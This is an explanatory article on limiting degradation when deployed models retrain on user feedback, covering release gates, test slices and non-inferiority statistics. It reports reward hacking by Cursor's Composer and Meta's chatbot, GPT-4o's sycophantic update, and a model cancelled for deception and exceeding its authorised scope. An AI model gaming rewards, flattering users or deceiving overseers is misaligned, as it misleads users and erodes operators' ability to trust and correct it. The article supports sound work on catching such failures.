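# Degradation limits on user-submitted updates to deployed models

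## How user corrections change a deployed model and what a blocking threshold does

A deployed AI model is one that the public or an organisation's staff already use. Users can complain about an answer, but most deployed models' weights (the numbers that determine their answers) do not change until the developer trains a new version. Some operators retrain every week, or every few hours, on the ratings, rewritten answers, and accepted or rejected suggestions that users supply during ordinary use. All users share the resulting model, so bad corrections from a few people can worsen everyone's answers. A degradation limit is the operator's rule for how much loss of quality is enough to stop an update.

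The incumbent is the model version now serving users, and a candidate is the incumbent with a batch of user-submitted updates applied. The gate is the procedure that tests the candidate and determines whether it replaces the incumbent. The blocking threshold is the smallest measured degradation at which the gate blocks an update or stops further ones.

### Routes from feedback to shared weights

A rating is the least informative kind of correction because it judges an answer without supplying a better one. Operators usually use ratings to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people will like and then scores the main model's answers during training. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart emoji that users of the company's chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received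 a heart. The team assembled a million labelled examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model on them. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using scores for hearts, helpfulness and safety together.

In a live A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts drew 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Heavy optimisation also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted. Across ten earlier model versions, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had correlated closely with the real change in hearts (0.95), and Han and colleagues propose gating releases on that score. They add that the gate needs separate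 checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. Their experiment supports this, because a gate based only on predicted hearts would have favoured the version with the sign-offs.

A model can be trained to imitate corrected answers. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a training loop around 40 customer-support staff at Airbnb. The system drafted two replies to each customer. The staff member picked the better one, recorded whether they used it and why, marked which retrieved help documents were relevant, and named any that were missing. Before training the model that writes replies, the researchers used a language model to filter out inconsistent or low-quality examples, which removed 34.5% of the total. The update cycle shrank from three months to weeks, and the share of relevant documents among the top 75 retrieved rose from 63.4% to 70.8%.

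In the Airbnb study, training on staff preferences alone raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only preferred replies that staff had also used, helpfulness reached 0.718 and citation accuracy 0.137. The same pool of corrections could therefore improve the model on one measure and damage it on another, depending on which examples the operator let in. Airbnb also had an easier task than an operator who takes corrections from the public, because its correctors were employees whose work it reviewed.

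Some methods learn from the user's next message instead of explicit ratings or corrections. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training a model to respond as it would if it had already seen the user's follow-up message. On real conversations, this improved instruction-following without degrading other capabilities. However, it is difficult to decide how broadly to apply what the model learns. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single message may imply several changes that hold under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. For example, a customer who asks for a shorter reply may want brevity only in that conversation.

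User reactions can also be sincere but mistaken. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small customer-service agents nightly on conversations that a separate model judged successful based on the customer's parting words. The simulated customers could not see the database where the agent made changes, and in 80% of the conversations used for training, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it.

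An operator can also edit a single fact directly in the weights. Knowledge-editing methods find the weights that most affect the model's answer about one subject, such as the length of a refund period. They then compute a small change that makes the model likely to give the new answer while disturbing other answers as little as possible. The same weights affect many other answers, so an edit can have side effects on questions nobody tested, and long runs of edits can make a model collapse.

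Federated learning moves the training itself onto users' devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it for data such as text typed on a phone, which is private and supplies its own labels, since the next word a person types is the right answer to a prediction of the next word. In each round the server sends the current weights to a random selection of devices. Device k trains on its own n_k examples and returns its new weights w_k, and the server then takes the weighted average

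w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

where n is the total number of examples. A device with 200 examples pulls the shared model twice as hard as a device with 100. The raw text never leaves the phone, but the returned weights reach every user through the average. The 2016 paper left devices that send corrupted updates outside its scope; when someone corrupts them on purpose, the practice is called poisoning.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google system in which phones upload encrypted training data that only programs listed in a public log can decrypt, inside protected server hardware. Google sees only anonymised results, so it cannot inspect a suspicious contribution and has to rely more on testing the finished model. It ran such a test for its Android keyboard, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The new model matched the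 old one on typing speed and on how often users changed its suggestions, while using a third of the privacy budget (a measure of how much the training could reveal about any one person). Matching the old model was enough in this case because the gain was in privacy.

### Corrections that stay in a memory

A user's correction can change a system's output without changing the model's weights. Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Repair*, kept a model frozen and stored users' comments in a lookup table. When a new output resembled one that a user had criticised, the system retrieved the old comment and passed it to a second model, which repaired the output. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests a similar arrangement for agents built on current large models, with feedback as little as one bit indicating whether the task succeeded.

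If each user has a separate memory, a wrong correction harms only the person who made it, and deleting the entry undoes the harm, so no shared gate is necessary. Freezing the model does not provide this protection if users share a memory. One customer's mistaken comment about refunds can then appear in the answers to every customer who asks about refunds, so a pooled memory needs the same testing as an update to the weights.

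### Cursor's update loop

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates a shared model from user behaviour several times a day. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each of the model's actions a number called a reward and training makes high-reward actions more likely. The company first applied this to Tab, its autocomplete feature. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25, so training teaches the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Users supplied the signal by pressing a key or not, without writing any corrections. The resulting model made 21%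 fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. The cycle, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set it out, runs as follows:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) to users, and software in the editor records how they respond.
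2. Data pipelines gather billions of tokens, or word fragments, from these interactions and convert the responses into rewards.
3. A training step adjusts all the model's weights in the direction that the rewards imply.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of evaluation suites, where Cursor looks for "significant regressions".
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the next round of data comes from people using it.

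The whole cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because this kind of training works best on data from the version of the model being trained. Data from older versions makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Step 4 uses test suites that can block a checkpoint. In a talk recorded in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson says that one of these suites, CursorBench, consists of private engineering tasks drawn mostly from Cursor's own code, which the company keeps out of training. Outsiders cannot tell what the blocking threshold is. Jackson and colleagues give no number for "significant" and do not report how many checkpoints the suites have stopped.

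Cursor reports an A/B test of Composer 1.5. Edits by the model that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains on measures close to what users care about, but without sample sizes or margins of error, it is hard to say how reliable the first two results are. The results also describe an older system, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* presents a newer model, released in May 2026.

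Cursor's two cases of reward hacking are more useful to anyone designing a gate. Composer often calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, so those calls carried no penalty, and Composer learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it did not write. Asking is often the right thing to do, so individual conversations could look reasonable while the overall rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function. In both cases, the fault was in how Cursor converted user behaviour into rewards. Blocking one checkpoint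 would have left that fault in place for the next one, five hours later.

### What the gate measures

A test prevents harmful updates only if there is a rule for acting on its results. In another of Kongsilp's experiments, a small shopping agent learned each night from simulated users' reactions and was tested each morning on a scale from 0 to 100. On the first day, three of five runs fell from about 13 to between 0 and 3 after learning from one to three polite give-ups ("thank you so much for trying") that the judging model had misclassified as successes. The test detected the drop immediately, but training always continued from the previous night's weights, and those three runs never recovered. A blocking threshold would have kept the earlier version in service.

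Kongsilp's exam was a held-out test, meaning that its items never entered training. If they had, a model could score well by memorising the answers. A frozen test set is a held-out test whose items also stay the same between updates, so each week's score covers the same questions.

Even a clean test gives only an estimate. Sampling error is the gap between a model's score on a limited set of items and the score it would get on all questions of that kind. It comes from chance in which items are included, and it shrinks as the test grows. Kongsilp's exam for airline customer service had 20 tasks, so each task was worth 5 points, and the paper treats changes of less than about 10 points as noise.

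In an invented example, a company runs a customer support assistant and trains it weekly on the corrections users submit. The current version correctly answers 3,600 of the 4,000 items in a frozen test set, an accuracy of 90%. The standard error, the usual measure of sampling error, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 4,000), or about 0.47 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side, so the assistant's accuracy on all such questions plausibly lies between 89.1% and 90.9%.

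Suppose this week's candidate in the invented example answers 3,580 items correctly, or 89.5%, a measured degradation of half a percentage point. The corrections may have done some harm, or the candidate may be just as good and by chance have lost 20 more items than it gained. Because both versions answer the same questions, the uncertainty in the difference depends on how many items one gets right and the other gets wrong, which the two totals alone don't determine.

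### Refusing an update and freezing the channel

Here, "minimum-degradation threshold" means the blocking threshold, which is the smallest measured drop that triggers a block. The phrase could also mean the smallest loss that a test can detect or the smallest loss that the operator minds. The tolerance is the largest true loss that one update is allowed to cause. It differs from the blocking threshold because measured drops include sampling error. If the invented company refused every candidate that scored even one item below the incumbent, it would reject nearly half of all updates that made no real difference, by chance alone. If it blocked only drops of at least three points, it could let through updates that gave customers over a hundred fewer correct answers in every 4,000.

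Operators can block updates by refusing one candidate or by freezing further updates, and they need a separate rule for each. When they refuse a candidate, they keep the current model in service, set the batch aside for inspection, and test next week's corrections separately. A freeze stops all further updates, or only those from one source or on one topic, until a review is complete. Operators base a refusal on the candidate's own test result. For a freeze, they need some reason to expect that the next batch will also be bad, such as a run of failures with a common cause or a fault like the ones Cursor found in its rewards.

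Suppose that, in the invented example, three weekly candidates in a row fail because they can no longer correctly answer some questions about refunds. Refusing a fourth would protect customers for another week but wouldn't fix the cause, and if the company keeps testing batches from a bad source, one will eventually pass by luck. Since every failure involved refunds, a better response is to freeze corrections about refunds and keep accepting those about deliveries.

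The opposite mistake is to freeze all updates after a single failed test. One unlucky sample then blocks good corrections along with bad ones, and the harm grows with time. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which fixed models, even with access to retrieved documents, lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on news questions within a few years. *Position* (2026), which argues for continual learning in deployed decision-making systems, holds that an operator who largely ignores feedback after deployment leaves "performance on the table indefinitely". This argument applies to freezes without an end date, but is weaker against a refusal, which sets the invented company back one week.

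## Deciding what counts as degradation

A gate can block only the losses that its tests measure. If a company tests only whether its support assistant gets facts right in English, an update that makes the assistant useless in Polish can pass, however strict the threshold. The operator therefore has to choose what to measure before setting a threshold, and every kind of measure misses some failures.

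### Frozen test sets

A frozen test set catches the loss of knowledge or skills that the model used to have.

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier That Teaches Itself*, based a gate on such a set. Their system, SIFT, sorts pages of business documents by type. A small, cheap model labels most pages and sends low-confidence ones to a large language model, whose answers become training data for the small model. Human reviewers correct some of the labels. The small model can retrain and replace itself without human approval, so the gate has to stop bad candidates on its own.

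SIFT's gate runs two checks, and failing either one blocks the candidate. One covers labels that the operator has named as critical, such as non-disclosure agreements. For each critical label the gate computes

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where precision P is the share of pages given the label that deserve it, and recall R is the share of pages deserving the label that receive it. The candidate fails if its F1 on any critical label is below the incumbent's. The other check scores the candidate on the frozen set, and a fall in critical-label F1 or in overall accuracy blocks it. Each check is a veto, so gains on common documents cannot make up for a loss on non-disclosure agreements. The protection depends on the operator's list, however. With no critical labels named, any candidate that trains successfully passes the first check.

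Răduță and colleagues tested the critical-label check on news articles, with Business as the critical topic. The starting classifier had an F1 of 0.609 on Business. Two candidates trained on labels from language models scored about 0.69, and the gate accepted them. When the researchers mislabelled 60% of the Business articles in the training data, the resulting candidate scored 0.345, and the gate blocked it. This is good evidence that the check stops large drops, but a fall of 26 points is easy to detect, and most bad weekly updates will do far less harm. The team did not test how the frozen set performs as incoming documents change over time, which is the situation it is meant for.

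A frozen set doesn't cover document types that appeared after it was compiled. Răduță and colleagues also point out that if the labelling model and the frozen set contain the same error, the small model can learn the error and still pass. For support assistants, the right answers also change. If the invented company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and users correct the assistant accordingly, the frozen set will count the correct answer as a mistake. The company has to retire such items and rescore the incumbent on those that remain. Even valid items become less useful as the company reuses them for more decisions.

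### Slices and individual answers

An average can conceal a severe loss in a small group. If slice g makes up a share s_g of the test items and its score changes by d_g, the overall change is

D = Σ s_g · d_g

Suppose 100 of the invented company's 4,000 test items are in Polish, and an update lowers accuracy on them by 30 percentage points. The overall score falls by only 0.75 points, and 30 new correct answers in English would cancel it out.

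Real updates replace right answers with wrong ones on this scale. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They counted negative flips, questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version got wrong. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, GSM8K contains school-level math word problems, and MATH contains competition math problems.

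| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers that turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |

On MMLU-Pro, Llama's average barely moved because about 259 newly correct answers nearly offset 277 newly wrong ones. Gemma improved by 14 points even though it missed a quarter of the questions it used to get right.

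A developer's new release changes a model much more than one batch of feedback does, so these rates don't predict the effect of weekly user corrections. Some of the lost answers were also lucky guesses, and a new version will miss some of those by chance. Llama 3 got fewer than a third of the MMLU-Pro questions right. Far fewer answers flipped on GSM8K, where Qwen 2.5 was right about 90% of the time.

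In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) separated chance from real change by asking each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. Cacioli set aside the questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Of the 952 that remained, 34% improved and 28% got worse by more than the variation between repeated answers could explain. The losses were concentrated in certain subjects. Llama got worse at physics but better at economics, law and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse at law. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, because chance could have produced its total number of worsened questions.

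Asking each question only once, as most test suites do, missed 42% of the questions on which Llama had really changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. The same Llama update slightly raised the average score in Cacioli's test and slightly lowered it in Sheng and Lu's, which used different questions and a different way of prompting. A change of about a point in an average score may therefore depend on the choice of questions and prompts.

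An operator should record flips in each slice as well as the net change. Slices are most useful where mistakes are serious (refunds, account security), where a group is too small to affect the average (a minority language), and where this week's corrections were concentrated. Topics close to the corrected ones also need slices, because changing the answer about refunds may also change the answer about exchanges. But a slice of 100 items has more than six times the sampling error of the full 4,000, so a drop needs a statistical test before it blocks an update. Slices also cover only the groups the operator has thought of.

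### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice. The update had passed OpenAI's numerical tests, none of which measured sycophancy.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers usually test many small training changes separately and then combine them into one candidate. The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. A gate therefore has to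 test the combined candidate, even if every change in it has already passed separately.

The candidate then went through OpenAI's review:

- Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those of behaviour.
- The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests of hallucination (invented facts) and deception more to follow progress than to stop launches.
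- In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the candidate seemed to like it.
- Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add detail from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Staff called the winning candidate HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

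The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the release, the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against the doubts of a few experts, and it decided to launch the update.

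- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday 25 April:** The rollout reached all users.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model's behaviour was not acceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

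In those few days, users complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Live use revealed the fault within a weekend, but everyone using the model was exposed to it.

The rollback did not fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the late-March version OpenAI returned to, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because GG had improved in mathematics, science and coding. A gate that compared HH's sycophancy only with GG's would have accepted GG's level as normal.

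OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is rough measurements or expert judgement and A/B tests look good. By September 2026 it had applied such a rule to a much newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked it to do. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting its own actions. OpenAI thus blocked the model for degradation on measures that its 2025 process would probably have used only to track progress.

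### Approval as both the reward and the test

OpenAI used thumbs ratings to train the GPT-4o update, and then used them again in an A/B test to help evaluate it. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings increases flattery, and the increase shows up in the test as an improvement. A larger A/B test would not help, because it would only measure the same biased ratings more precisely.

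Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on approval has this effect. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the probability that the model agrees with it before training. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, the probability changes by

Δ = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here r is an answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the average over the correcting ones, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy rises when m₁ is larger than m₀. For example, with p = 0.2, m₁ = 1.5 and m₀ = 1, Z is 1.1 and agreement rises from 20% to about 27%. If the model never agrees with the false belief before training, p is zero and agreement stays at zero.

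Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They had several models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question in a set where the user had made a mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting answers by reward then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Training on approval can thus make a model more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority, and an average approval score would not distinguish these effects.

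Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since that person may share the mistake in it. They have not tested this, but nearly all the user feedback an operator receives comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

Waiting for longer-term signals is only a partial remedy, because satisfaction can last for months and still be a poor guide to whether the answers are good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But HH had also won on daily return. Platformer describes a study in which people placed more trust in chatbots that had endorsed their behaviour and were more inclined to consult them again. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported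 that about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily and that some of them were protesting.

Approval is still worth collecting, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An operator can treat a sharp fall in approval as a reason to investigate, but should not let a rise in approval offset a failure on another measure. The measures that decide whether a model has degraded need to come from a source that training did not optimise, such as answers staff have checked against company policy.

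### Behaviour tests and live signals

The simplest sycophancy test presents false claims and counts how often the model agrees. A model that rejects everything users say would get a perfect score, but that would be a serious fault in a system that learns from corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that suppressing users' influence can make a model less reliable if it also stops accepting good evidence. A gate therefore needs both prompts where the user is wrong and prompts where the user is right.

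A single score may also be too coarse. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) separates agreement with false statements from excessive praise of a user's work and excessive validation of a user's moral views, and argues that fixing one may not fix the others. A support assistant mostly needs testing for agreement with false statements, while a general chatbot needs testing for all three.

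Safety tests catch known kinds of harmful answers, such as revealing another customer's address, but they can miss harms they don't test for and can flag acceptable answers as harmful. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one low score on hateful content to requests to translate existing text, which its policies allow. Someone has to read the failed items before concluding that the model got worse.

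Live signals cover new questions and habits that fixed tests don't. They are most convincing when they agree with an offline test of the same behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy on fixed prompts fell from 0.145 with the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 with GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

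Live averages, like test averages, can hide effects concentrated in a small group of users. OpenAI's study of emotional reliance on ChatGPT found such use concentrated among a small group of heavy users and noted that the effect might not show up in platform-wide trends. Users also cannot report failures they do not notice. In Kongsilp's simulations, customers thanked an agent that had failed. Because live tests can miss these problems and expose real people to them, they belong after the offline tests.

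The choice of live signal matters too. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people accomplish what they came for, though it still tracks how often they return. A support company could count customers who contact it again about the same problem within a week. An assistant cannot easily lower that number with flattery, but the number also falls when customers give up.

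None of these measures is a defence against deliberate poisoning that leaves ordinary answers unchanged.

### Measuring what the corrections taught

An operator could pass every test described so far by never updating the model, so a gate that records only losses will favour candidates that learned nothing.

*OCRR* (Online Correction Recovery Rate), a benchmark by Grassi (2026), measures both how well a system learns from corrections and how well it keeps its accuracy on what it was first trained on. One task uses Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 categories. Grassi trained each system on 67 categories, then sent it questions from the other ten and corrected every wrong answer. At the end, Grassi measured accuracy on the new categories and on the original ones.

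| System | New categories | Original categories |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier, no updates | 0% | 95.2% |
| LwF, which penalises departures from the old model's answers | 11.8% | 94.9% |
| EWC, which penalises changes to important weights | 40.5% | 94.6% |
| Online logistic regression | 86.7% | 0% |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to a language model | 77.1% | 10.8% |
| kNN-LM, a fixed classifier plus stored examples | 82.3% | 96.3% |
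| Grassi's system of stored corrections | 88.7% | 95.4% |

A gate that measured only accuracy on the original categories would rank the fixed classifier close to the top. One that measured only accuracy on corrections would accept logistic regression, which had forgotten everything it had learned before. Grassi's system and the older kNN-LM avoided this trade-off in the comparison by storing corrections as examples. The comparison puts methods that change weights at a disadvantage, because they had to take a training step after every correction. An operator who trains weekly can mix in old examples, which Grassi acknowledges may improve retention. Sorting questions into categories is also easier to score than writing replies. The reason for reporting both numbers holds regardless of which system performed best.

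The hypothetical company can measure uptake by having staff verify a random sample of each week's corrections and write a reworded question for each, which it keeps out of training. Verification is essential because a model that readily learns wrong corrections is getting worse.

### A scorecard for the invented assistant

The table continues the example in which the candidate scored half a point below the incumbent. All figures are invented. "Can block" means a large enough loss on that row stops the update, regardless of the other rows. "Alert" means a person must investigate the result before release.

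| Measure | Incumbent | Candidate | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen test set, all 4,000 items | 90.0% | 89.5% | Can block |
| Deliveries slice, 1,600 items | 91.0% | 92.4% | Can block |
| Accounts slice, 1,000 items | 89.6% | 90.2% | Can block |
| Refunds slice, 800 items | 90.0% | 84.0% | Can block |
| Product faults slice, 600 items | 88.0% | 88.0% | Can block |
| Right answers that turned wrong | n/a | 110 of 3,600 | Alert |
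| Reveals another customer's data, 500 prompts | 0 | 0 | Can block |
| Agrees with a false claim about policy, 400 prompts | 5% | 11% | Can block |
| Accepts a valid correction, 400 prompts | 93% | 94% | Can block |
| Concerns from staff who tried it by hand | None | "Gives in too easily" | Can block |
| Uptake of verified corrections, 200 questions | 45% | 75% | Alert |
| User approval, as predicted by the reward model | 71% | 74% | Alert |
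| Repeat contacts within a week, small live trial | 12% | Not run | Alert |

The candidate lost 110 right answers and gained 90, and chance alone could produce that difference. But in the refunds slice it lost 60 and gained only 12, and small gains on deliveries and accounts offset most of that loss in the total. It also agrees with false claims about company policy more than twice as often as before, which fits what the staff noticed. The company blocks the update because of these two results and does not run the live trial.

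The flip count only raises an alert because every update changes some answers. Repeat contacts also only raise an alert, since a courier strike could increase them in any week. Low uptake calls for an explanation rather than a block because it would leave customers no worse off than before. Uptake is high this week, so the company knows the batch contains good corrections worth recovering. Predicted approval rose by three points, and the company would have released the update if that had been the only measure.

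## Setting the tolerance for a single update

The hypothetical candidate's drop on refunds was enough to block it, but its overall loss of half a point could have been due to chance. Before testing a candidate, the company has to decide how much true loss to tolerate and what the gate should do if the test is inconclusive.

### Two burdens of proof

Operators who release a model because they found "no significant regression" are presuming that the candidate is harmless and blocking it only when the test shows harm. They can instead presume harm and accept a candidate only when the test rules out a loss larger than the tolerance. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Drug trials use it to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not meaningfully worse than the standard one, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the same use for predictive models whose practical advantages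 do not show up in their scores. For a model that learns from its users, the advantage is that the update includes their new corrections.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, set the two rules side by side. Let D be the measured change in score (negative for a loss), σ its standard error and ε the tolerance. At 95% confidence, the gates accept a candidate when

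harm-shown gate: D + 1.645σ ≥ −ε

non-inferiority gate: D − 1.645σ ≥ −ε

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because each gate guards against error in only one direction. The formulas differ by a single sign, so a small test, which has a large σ, makes the harm-shown gate easier to pass and the non-inferiority gate harder.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a candidate truly loses 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The harm-shown gate accepts this candidate 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority gate accepts it less than 0.1% of the time.

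They also simulated a candidate that lost 2.2 points on one slice, against a tolerance of 2, and improved on all the others. With 512 items per slice, the harm-shown gate released it in 92.7% of trials when there was one slice and in 99.7% when there were 32. The rate rose because the gate used a standard correction for multiple comparisons, which requires stronger evidence of harm on each slice as the number of slices grows. The non-inferiority gate released the candidate in fewer than 3% of trials in both cases. The candidate was only 0.2 points over the limit, so releasing it would usually have done little more harm than the operator had agreed to, which makes the 20-point example more worrying.

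The next table applies both rules to the invented assistant, with a tolerance of 1 point for the non-inferiority gate and none for the harm-shown gate. It gives the chance that a candidate passes if the two versions differ in correctness on 6% of items.

| True change in accuracy | Harm-shown, 400 items | Harm-shown, 4,000 items | Non-inferiority, 400 items | Non-inferiority, 4,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
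| None | 95% | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| −0.5 points | 89% | 64% | 11% | 36% |
| −1 point | 80% | 17% | 5% | 5% |
| −2 points | 50% | under 0.1% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

On a 400-item test, "no significant regression" is weak evidence that a candidate is harmless, since a candidate that loses 2 points has an even chance of getting that result. The non-inferiority gate refuses four in five harmless candidates on a test of that size. A small test therefore hurts customers under the harm-shown rule, while under the non-inferiority rule it hurts the operator, whose updates are refused and who so has a reason to build a larger test.

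On tests with more than about 6,500 items, the harm-shown gate is stricter than the non-inferiority test. It has no tolerance, so it blocks any loss it can detect. On 100,000 items, it would block a measured drop of 0.13 points. The gate is too lenient on small tests and too strict on large ones to be a good basis for a blocking threshold, so the rest of this section uses the non-inferiority test.

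### The arithmetic of a paired test

The incumbent and the candidate answer the same questions, so only the questions on which one is right and the other wrong can affect the comparison. Score each item −1 if the candidate newly gets it wrong, +1 if it newly gets it right, and 0 otherwise. The change in accuracy, D, is the average of these scores. If d is the share of items that are not zero, the variance of one score is d − D². D² is tiny when the change is small, so

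standard error of D ≈ √(d / n)

where n is the number of items.

The candidate in the invented scorecard changed 200 of 4,000 answers, so d is 5% and the standard error is 0.35 points. The allowance for sampling error is 1.645 times that, or 0.58 points. The measured drop was 0.5 points, so the true loss could plausibly be as large as 1.08 points. That exceeds the tolerance of 1 point, so the non-inferiority gate narrowly blocks the candidate on its overall score. The harm-shown gate would have accepted that score because the measured drop is smaller than the allowance for sampling error.

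Suppose that in a typical week d is 6%. The standard error is then 0.39 points and the allowance is 0.64. With a tolerance of 1 point, a measured drop of up to 0.36 points passes, which on 4,000 items is a net loss of at most 14 right answers. The blocking threshold is much smaller than the tolerance because the test may have understated the candidate's true drop.

Power is the probability that a harmless candidate passes. To reach 80% power with tolerance m, the test needs

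n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · d / m²

items, where 0.842 is the normal-distribution value for 80%. With d at 6% and a tolerance of 1 point, n is about 3,700, so the company's test set is just large enough. Halving the tolerance quadruples the requirement to about 14,800. If the company adopted a half-point tolerance without enlarging its test set, a candidate would have to beat the incumbent by 0.14 points to pass.

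The result depends heavily on d, and 6% may be too low. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured d in 1,707 comparisons between language models and versions compressed to reduce running costs. The median was 12%, and the middle half of the comparisons lay between 6.4% and 22.5%. At 12%, a 1-point tolerance requires about 7,400 items. Test difficulty did not determine d; the median was 4.8% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 14% on the easier MMLU. A week of corrections is a different kind of change from compression, so an operator should measure d on its own past updates.

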